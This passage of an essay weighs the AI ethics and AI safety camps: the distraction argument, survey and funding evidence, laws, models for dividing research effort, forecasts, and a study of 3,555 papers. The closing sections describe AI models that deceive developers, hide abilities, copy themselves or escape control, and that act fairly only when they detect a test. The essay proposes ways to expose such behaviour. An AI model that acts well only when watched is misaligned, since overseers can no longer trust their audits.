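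The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose authors objected. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on ethical AI at Google, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied more fully on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for their products' outputs. They also wanted the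 people most affected, such as data workers and artists, to have a say.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) supports part of this complaint. It explains that the pause wouldn't have applied to systems already on the market, so a biased hiring tool would have stayed in use. This shows that the letter was narrow, but it doesn't show that the letter stopped anybody from regulating hiring tools.

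On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature* responded with an editorial that called such narratives "fearmongering" and asked for discussion of actual risks.

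Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender developed the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of real harm included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft through management software. They accused company laboratories of publishing poor research that draws regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They also described chatbots as unable to reason, which is much harder to defend now. But regulators could be focusing on the wrong problems however capable the models are.

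Meredith Whittaker, another co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI already threatens low-paid workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argued that if society waits for a threat that also affects the most privileged person in the world, it implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then.

Whittaker's argument is about whose danger counts, so no survey could refute it. It's a good argument against anyone who would leave present harms until later. It's weaker against people who want to act on both present harms and the risk of extinction, and extinction would also kill the people Whittaker wants to protect.

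### The argument returns in 2026

Talk of AI catastrophe reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted about the danger. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Within days, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined calls for a slowdown.

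In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious, because opposition to data centres and support for banning AI from classrooms were both growing. Lennard argued that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms, whatever the executives really believe. The argument doesn't depend on guessing at motives, but it leaves open whether the talk has distracted people from those harms.

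Bender had made a similar argument to the BBC in May. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying companies use claims of power to distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour.

Gebru's version of the argument is more about law. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, interviewed her two days after President Trump and leading AI executives signed voluntary safety standards. Gebru said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

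In November, Duran (2026) asked Timnit Gebru in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* how the idea of a godlike AI had become so influential. Gebru said AI executives' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She connected the warnings to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public and win defence contracts, but then said the companies were also using the warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Her explanation is hard to test because it fits whether or not the companies sell shares.

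### Does the public stop caring about present harms?

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports an experiment with 10,800 people recruited online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part in more than one study.

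The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present problems such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

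Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3.

To test for distraction, the researchers checked whether the same headlines lowered people's ratings of present harms. The table shows the change compared with people who had read nothing. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

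| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
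| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes went the opposite way from what the distraction claim predicts, although only one was statistically significant. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it, and its reported p-value implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 would be surprising. The paper's title is firmer than these results justify. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

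Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. This isn't evidence against distraction, since people could start out very worried about bias and still become less worried after hearing about catastrophe.

The experiment also let participants rate every risk highly without choosing between them. A person can give both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but has limited time to read about them. The researchers also collected rankings of different risks and signatures on a petition, which would involve more of a choice, but they used only the ratings to test for distraction. And participants answered soon after reading five short items, whereas the panic of September 2026 lasted for days and filled the news.

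In late 2023, someone working in AI governance who is closer to the safety community than to AI ethics compared Google searches from before and after that spring's letters. Search interest in "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and the AI Now Institute was higher afterwards. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) cites these results.

Searches for nearly everything about AI rose that year, so the analysis adjusted for general interest in AI. After this adjustment, extra interest in extinction was associated with slightly more searches for algorithmic bias, though this could have been chance, and with fewer for copyright. The adjustment depended on no other event affecting both kinds of search, an assumption its author admitted was wrong.

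*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens others. The rise in Study 1 fits this, but the weaker results in Study 3 don't establish it. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is much less informative about whether editors who run a story on extinction drop one about a biased hiring tool.

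### Why public opinion can't settle the rest

A survey of the public can't show what legislators, funders or companies do. A legislator may hear far more from lobbyists than from voters, and a foundation's grants can depend on a few trustees. Even if every voter cared as much about bias as before, a parliament with one free day to discuss AI could spend it debating the risk of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

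### Money and researchers

If warnings about catastrophe took money from work on present harms, the groups doing that work should have found it harder to raise funds after spring 2023. There is no sign of this among the largest American funders of these groups. DAIR received $1 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its latest Ford grant is larger still per year. The MacArthur Foundation's latest grant to DAIR is slightly smaller per year than its 2021 grant. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work mostly on AI's present effects.

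These figures can't show how much the groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August 2023 awards before the letters. But most large donors to AI safety weren't previously paying for research on discrimination, so their donations are less likely to have taken money away from it. The clearest recent loss of funding, the National Science Foundation's cancelled grants, came from a change in the agency's priorities.

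The claim is more plausible for researchers' time, because a doctoral student can work on only one thesis at a time. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article about how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". But a few campuses are poor evidence of a wider shift, and AI ethics loses a researcher only when a student who would have worked on a problem like racial bias studies loss of control instead, not when the student would otherwise have taken a job making advertising software. Nobody seems to have asked enough safety researchers what they gave up to know which case is more common. On present evidence, the claim about money looks wrong and the claim about talent is unproven.

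### Which harms do laws address?

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps so that they can test each one. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. These effects, in turn, are supposed to distract from present harms.

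For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They accept that executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but think this comes from the executives' wealth and position, as it did in the tobacco and energy industries. They also find no evidence that warnings caused the investment boom, which ChatGPT's success explains more simply.

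They do admit some trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias might focus on cleaning training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider useless. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to check the reasoning closely. The weakest part is the evidence about companies. It includes Google's apology for biased images as a sign that companies care about present harms, but an apology after bad publicity doesn't show what a company says to legislators.

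Their evidence on law is stronger, but it stops in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The table extends the comparison to later measures.

| Law or government body | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order on AI (2023) | Bias, fraud, job losses | Safety tests of the most powerful models |
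| EU AI Act (2024) | Duties for AI used in hiring, credit and other sensitive decisions | Extra duties for the most capable general models |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (signed September 2025) | Largely outside its scope | Incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage |
| California's employment rules (in force October 2025) | Discrimination by automated hiring tools | Outside their scope |
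| Britain's AI Security Institute (renamed February 2025) | Crime such as fraud and child abuse images, but not bias | Cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons |

California's two measures suggest that legislatures can address more than one kind of harm. The employment rules took effect two days after Newsom signed the act on catastrophic risks. Different bodies wrote them, so work on one did not have to delay the other.

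Governments that have weakened protections against discrimination have usually given reasons other than catastrophic risk. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, including its provisions on both bias and safety tests. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, he objected that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. The European Commission proposed delaying the duties on hiring tools as part of an effort to reduce the burden on business.

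The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) describes the same pressure in Canada. Its author was one of only four people focused on safety on a government task force of thirty, and writes that everyone else was there to talk about growth. Enthusiasm for growth can crowd out rules on both bias and catastrophe.

The best evidence for the critics' claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms comes from Britain. At its AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. When the government later renamed its AI Safety Institute, it said that the institute wouldn't focus on bias. The *International AI Safety Report* also dropped bias in 2026.

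The summit's organisers had argued that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with discrimination. This division of work is reasonable, provided those bodies get the staff and technical access they need, since an equality regulator can do little about bias in a model it can't test.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

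The claim about law is partly right. Concern about catastrophe has shaped a few specialised bodies that now do little or nothing about bias. It hasn't displaced laws on discrimination in general, and hostility to regulation has damaged those laws more.

### Do companies promote the warnings to avoid liability?

Critics have some good evidence that AI companies prefer rules that spare their current products. In AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, Sarah Myers West points out that OpenAI qualifies its calls for regulation by asking for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. The Nation noted in 2023 that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over the bloc's planned AI law, a threat he soon withdrew. At the same time, he was proposing rules that only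 companies rich enough to invest in safety could meet.

That supports a charge of selective lobbying. The stronger charge, that companies spread fear of extinction to escape liability, fits the evidence less well. If such warnings protected the industry, most of the industry should have repeated them, but for years the leaders of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia mostly played down the danger. Meta made the distraction argument itself while facing complaints about misinformation and privacy. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, alongside Gebru as a critic of speculation about the future.

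People who want less regulation also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. In a September broadcast carried by the public television station TPT, reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using gloomy claims to promote its models and raise money. Gebru wants courts to hold the companies liable under existing laws, while Sacks is wary of new rules, so their agreement about motives is little help to a voter choosing a policy.

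The bill that Newsom vetoed would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and face legal action if they failed to. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Their opposition makes the statement look less like a plan to obtain favorable regulation, but it also gives critics a reason to doubt executives who call for regulation but oppose specific bills.

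Many of the people warning of catastrophe have little to gain financially from doing so. Ramkumar made this point about Coxon, who had left Anthropic and didn't stand to gain from regulation. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of billionaires, held a panel on AI's existential threat this year. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) presented the panel as part of a "descent into doomerism". People with no financial interest can still be wrong, but marketing doesn't explain why they give these warnings.

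The fear is also older than the products. Gebru told Duran that when she asked Musk about it in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, he answered that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human. Executives could still have found a profitable use for a belief they already sincerely held.

The warnings would be an odd defence against liability, though, because a company that has publicly called its technology dangerous may find it harder to tell a court that it couldn't have foreseen an injury. Companies accused of present harms have relied on more ordinary defences. OpenAI pointed to its supplier, Workday to attorney-client privilege and xAI to an exemption for its turbines.

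Internal documents, such as an email or a lobbying plan linking the warnings to avoiding liability, could settle the question of motive. Without such evidence, the fair conclusion is that some companies use talk of catastrophe selectively, but nobody has shown that they promote it to avoid liability.

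## The case for dividing the work

Reading about catastrophe probably doesn't stop people from caring about biased hiring tools, but a researcher still has to choose which problem to work on. In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) argued that the two communities needn't fight over this choice. Piper pointed out that climate researchers who study present-day warming don't usually condemn colleagues who study its long-term effects, and that a healthy field has "plenty of room for people to work on different problems".

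The comparison has a weakness. Cutting emissions helps with both heatwaves now and the worst warming later. A rule that removes racial gaps from a letting agency's shortlists does nothing to keep a far more capable AI system under control. The case for dividing the work therefore needs more than the climate analogy, and it can be set out in steps:

1. Present-day harms and the risk of catastrophe both matter.
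2. People differ in their skills and motives, so someone who works well on one problem may be of little use on the other.
3. As more people work on a problem, each extra person achieves less.
4. Work on one problem doesn't undo work on the other.
5. So a researcher may choose either.

Krakovna (2018) supports several of these steps in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, a Future of Life Institute post. Krakovna argued that people who care most about social justice are more likely to study algorithmic bias, while those who care most about the long-term future are more likely to study superintelligence. Krakovna saw little competition for money or researchers, though long-term safety was still a tiny field in 2018. Krakovna did see competition for media coverage, and would have been happy for journalists to drop superintelligence altogether and write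 about today's systems.

### Kitcher's chemists

Philosophers of science have studied how a community should divide its work. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who all want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so everyone chooses it. But only model-building would have solved the problem, so the community is still working on it even though each chemist chose sensibly.

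Kitcher assumed that a method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few people and then levels off:

chance of success with n people = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance with unlimited people, and k sets how quickly the chance rises as people join. If there are N chemists and at most one method can work, the best number to put on the first method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

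Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the methods' limits are 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building. The best division puts 57 chemists on crystallography and 43 on model-building, which gives the community an 83% chance of success. If all 100 choose crystallography, the chance is 60%.

Kitcher then replaced these high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want a prize. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as it gets crowded, and some chemists leave it. In the same example they settle into a split of 72 and 28, with an 81% chance of success. Ambition can therefore lead people to divide the work usefully without anyone planning it.

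The result changes if the first few people using a method achieve almost nothing until others join them. Splitting a small community might then leave both groups too small to succeed. Kitcher found that if the better method could absorb every available worker, they should all use it. One person who leaves a popular method may achieve nothing, but a whole laboratory that switches together might succeed. This matters for AI because some subjects have very few researchers. If a proper test takes five people to build, a fifth linguist working on how models treat Nigerian English might achieve more than the fourth did.

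Kitcher's chemists also share a single goal, so they can compare methods by how likely each is to achieve it. Fair access to housing and human control of AI are different goals. Achieving one doesn't make the other unnecessary, which strengthens the case for working on both. But the two goals can't be measured on a common scale, so somebody has to decide how much a fairer rental market counts against a smaller chance of catastrophe.

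Kitcher raised the question of dividing people between whole fields only at the end, and noted that retraining could be an obstacle. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* argues that institutions inside and outside science help decide who works on what, and that training and recruitment need careful planning because scientists can't easily switch methods.

### How much effort should each problem get?

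A simple formula shows how two goals might share one pool of effort. Let x be the share that goes to problem A, and let a and b be the weights that somebody gives to problems A and B:

total benefit = a√x + b√(1 − x)

The square roots mean that four times the effort gives only twice the benefit. The total is highest when an extra hour would do equal good on either problem, which happens at:

x = a² / (a² + b²)

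If A has twice the weight of B, its best share of the effort is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. The total benefit is then 2.24, compared with 2.12 for an even split and 2.00 if all the effort goes to A. Someone who considers catastrophe twice as important as present-day harms can therefore still want a fifth of the effort to go to those harms.

The formula is only an illustration, and its answer depends heavily on two guesses. If A has ten times the weight of B, its share of the effort rises to 99%. The share also rises if extra effort loses its value more slowly. With x^0.9 in place of the square root, a problem with twice the weight gets 99.9% of the effort. Nobody has measured how quickly returns fall in AI ethics or AI safety, so the formula can't be used to set a budget.

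The best use of a newcomer's time depends on what other people are already doing. Suppose 95% of the effort goes to A, which has twice the weight of B. An extra hour on B would then do more than twice as much good as an extra hour on A. If the effort were split evenly, an extra hour on A would do twice as much good as one on B.

### Permissible for a person, best for a field

If the argument is right, a researcher may choose either problem, but the present division of people and money could still be a bad one. Similarly, a young doctor may choose dermatology, but a country with a thousand dermatologists and no cancer specialists has a serious problem. No single dermatologist caused that problem, but the people who fund training places should have noticed it.

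Foundations and governments are in the same position with AI. They can't defend a set of grants by pointing out that each researcher made a permissible choice, because deciding how to divide money among problems is their job. They need to compare the problems and find out which have too few people working on them.

A researcher's freedom also depends on the earlier steps being true, and some people doubt that both problems matter enough to deserve attention. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, explains how a concern for equality can lead to this doubt. If every life counts equally, including future lives, and far more people may live in the future than now, then anything that affects only the present can seem trivial. Baum notes the irony that the principle behind opposition to racism can also lead people to neglect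 racial bias.

Some people have also doubted the value of work on long-term risk. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody could work on it productively yet. That objection is much weaker now that researchers can run experiments on models that do much of what people once only imagined. The argument for putting long-term risk first for the sake of future lives is harder to answer, but it requires confidence that today's work will change the distant future, and many people reasonably think that those who are worst off now have a special claim to help.

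### When safety work builds better products

A more damaging objection is that safety research helps companies build the systems it is supposed to make safe. Piper reports that pessimists see nearly all work on AI ethics, safety and alignment as work on more powerful AI "but with better PR".

The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing it while he led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The method made models more polite, but it also gave companies assistants they could sell, which probably brought in more money to build the next ones.

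The objection applies to some safety research more than to the rest. A better way to make a model follow instructions also improves the product. A test that reveals a model cheating on its tasks may delay the product's release, though the developer could also use the result to improve the model. Calling a project safety work therefore isn't enough to justify it, and researchers need to ask what a company would do with the result and whether the company would soon have reached it anyway.

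Fixes for present-day harms can backfire too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes a finding that methods for reducing toxic language made models biased against marginalised groups. It also quotes a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than making it only one or the other. Work on one problem can therefore affect another, but many pairs of projects don't interfere with each other. For example, a lawsuit over gas turbines in Mississippi doesn't make it harder to study whether models deceive their developers.

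### Do short timelines settle the question?

If AI is likely to escape human control within two years, perhaps everyone who can help should drop other work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, strengthened this argument on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which started from an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. METR thought that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

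Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot, a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They consider it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the most advanced AI development.

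In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up research without much more computing power or new data.

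The difference matters for a field's priorities. Suppose a funder weighs the risk in proportion to the chance of such an acceleration, and would divide its money evenly if that chance were 20%. At 50%, the weight would be 2.5 times as large, and the square-root formula would give the risk 2.5² / (2.5² + 1), or 86%, of the money, leaving 14% for present-day harms. This calculation understates the disagreement, because Kokotajlo also expects people to lose control of the resulting systems unless companies slow down, and Erdil doesn't.

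Forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A doctorate takes several years, so a student who chose a topic to fit the latest forecast could find that forecast out of date long before finishing.

Short timelines are a weaker reason to change fields for people who have already specialised. Someone who tests chatbots in Yoruba or represents rejected tenants can't easily become an expert on the inside of neural networks within a year or so. The AI Futures Project's main proposal, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, also depends less on machine learning researchers than on lawyers, negotiators and people who know how to make companies disclose information they would rather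 keep private. Researchers who study present-day harms have some of that experience.

On Erdil's median forecast, employers and hospitals would use imperfect AI for another fourteen years before full automation, which is a long time to leave biased tools uncorrected. Short timelines are therefore a strong reason to direct flexible money and undecided students towards preventing catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to tell everyone else to stop working on present-day harms. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

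### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things at once, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, when its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be.

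Three cases show how the answers come apart. The middle one fits neither label.

| | A hiring tool rejects applicants by race this year | Years of such tools make inequality permanent | An AI system escapes human control in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | Already in use | Already in use | Much more advanced |
| When do people feel the effects? | Now | Over decades | Soon, and perhaps permanently |
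| How certain are the effects? | Researchers can measure them | Hard to predict | Experts disagree |
| How extreme could they be? | Serious for those rejected | Severe and hard to reverse | Catastrophic for everyone |

Prunkl and Whittlestone worked mostly on the longer-term effects of AI that already existed or soon would, and they worried that researchers would neglect cases like the middle one. The usual label for the last column, "long-term," also fits poorly. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, such a risk could arrive before a court decides whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

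The labels also lead people to answer arguments their opponents didn't make. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI wasn't close, and so wasn't a threat to humanity. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument didn't depend on superhuman AI being close. They actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and useful yet. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay critical of the coverage of existential risk, similarly complains that people conflate speculative dangers with present harms, and large language models with older statistical software.

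Researchers may disagree about facts, such as how fast AI will improve or whether anyone can influence it, and about values, such as whether to help the worst-off people first. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to state their beliefs about both when they explain their priorities. Evidence could bring Erdil and Kokotajlo closer together within a year or two, but it won't settle whether a person alive today has a stronger claim than one who might live in 2300.

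### Shared causes and shared rules

Baum, who calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", proposes a way to end the quarrel without separating them. Baum argues that the important division is between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be on the same side.

Baum suggests starting by making it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. Campaigns could concentrate on current problems, which interest more people, and the habit might last as AI becomes more powerful. Baum also recommends technical research that is useful for AI at any level of capability, and policies that build expertise in government.

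This seems right about norms and expertise but incomplete about power. Many critics of AI companies don't think the problem is researchers who lack concern for society. Gebru objects that executives who profess such concern still want to police themselves, and a societalist label would suit those executives very well.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in a 2023 TIME essay that present harms and catastrophic risks have common causes. The cases in this field give that idea some support. Developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do, which makes it hard to find racial bias and to rule out deception. Companies also control most of the evidence about their own products. Workday kept its bias tests private, and a laboratory that found signs of dangerous behaviour might want to do the same.

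When the two problems share a cause, one rule can help with both. A law could give independent auditors access to a company's models and test results, protect employees who report dangers, and require companies to report serious incidents. An auditor could then look for racial gaps in a hiring model or for signs that a model hides its abilities. These audits would require much the same access but different tests and expertise.

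Shared rules can't address every harm. The four-fifths rule can't stop an AI system from copying itself to another computer, and strict security for a model's weights won't help a tenant whose enquiry went unanswered. A combined law might also fail because of opposition to one half of it, a risk California avoided with separate measures.

### What 3,555 papers show about separation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers from conferences, journals, and the websites of laboratories and researchers. The search ended in July 2025.

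A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns or methods. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The table shows the results for the 3,536 papers whose full text was available online.

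| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4% of the ethics and safety papers were disengaged from the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to it. Open hostility was rare, but ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing. One ethics paper argued that fears about future threats obscure harms that existing systems already cause.

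Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but the scores can't show intent. A paper on facial recognition that never mentions loss of control would score 1 for engagement even if its authors had only kept to their subject. Most specialists do this, and a field that had divided its work sensibly would also contain many such papers. The 95.4% figure and the co-author network, in which most links stayed within one community, are therefore good evidence of separation, but they don't show whether it is harmful.

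The smaller categories are less certain. The researchers checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in them, along with 100 of the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model was modest at first. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These values rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement. A sample of 100 could also easily miss a low error rate. If 1% of the disengaged papers belonged elsewhere, that would be about 34 papers, more than the whole confrontation category.

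Papers that engaged with the other field did so mainly on questions of value. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontation papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A bridging paper might use a safety method, such as a reward model, to study whose values an AI system should follow. Confrontation papers expressed doubt that developers could combine conflicting values into a single target. No paper in either group dealt with making models robust against attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

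The case for dividing the work recommends something close to compartmentalized coexistence, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as an arrangement where one group handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the pieces fit together. They accept that it has advantages, since groups that disagree deeply can still form a coalition and present a united front to regulators.

Critics of dividing the work object that some problems belong to neither field and so get no attention. Each field may also spend years rediscovering what the other already knows. And people can borrow the other field's language as cover without changing what they do, as a company might by adding a paragraph about fairness to a safety plan.

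These are good reasons for some people, though not everyone, to work across the boundary, and the study suggests that few do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend only bridging particular research problems, not merging communities or philosophies, and acknowledge that bridging might sometimes weaken useful opposition. They also left out the influence of funding, which they think may be the main cause of confrontation.

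Their list of shared problems includes how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other, who should control openly released models, and what happens when many AI systems fail together. Only six papers across the fields discussed the last problem. Public oversight appeared in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety but only one of the 21 from AI ethics, which is surprising because AI ethics researchers have long asked for accountability.

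### Models that recognise a test

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the largest opportunity in working out what tests of AI can prove. About three-quarters of the engaged papers from each field discussed the evidence behind claims of safety. An ethics paper criticized many benchmarks for not clearly defining what they measure. A safety paper warned that a probe, a tool for reading a model's internal activations, might detect a word such as "not" when its makers thought it detected truth.

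Models that can detect a test are a problem for both fields, one that neither could easily solve alone. Models can usually identify an obvious fairness audit, and safety researchers likewise worry that a model may behave well only when it detects signs of an evaluation.

Two specialists could divide the work of testing the letting agency's chatbot. Someone who knows housing discrimination would write realistic enquiries, including some in African American English by people who speak it, and match them in pairs. A safety researcher would look for a direction in the model's activations that separates tests from ordinary use. The researcher could then edit that direction out, much as Karvonen and Marks did with race, and the two would run every pair with and without the edit. They would also repeat some enquiries unchanged to measure how much the chatbot's replies vary by chance.

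Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap in viewings between white and Black applicants is zero in the ordinary audit and five percentage points after the edit. The chatbot may have been treating applicants equally only because it detected the audit.

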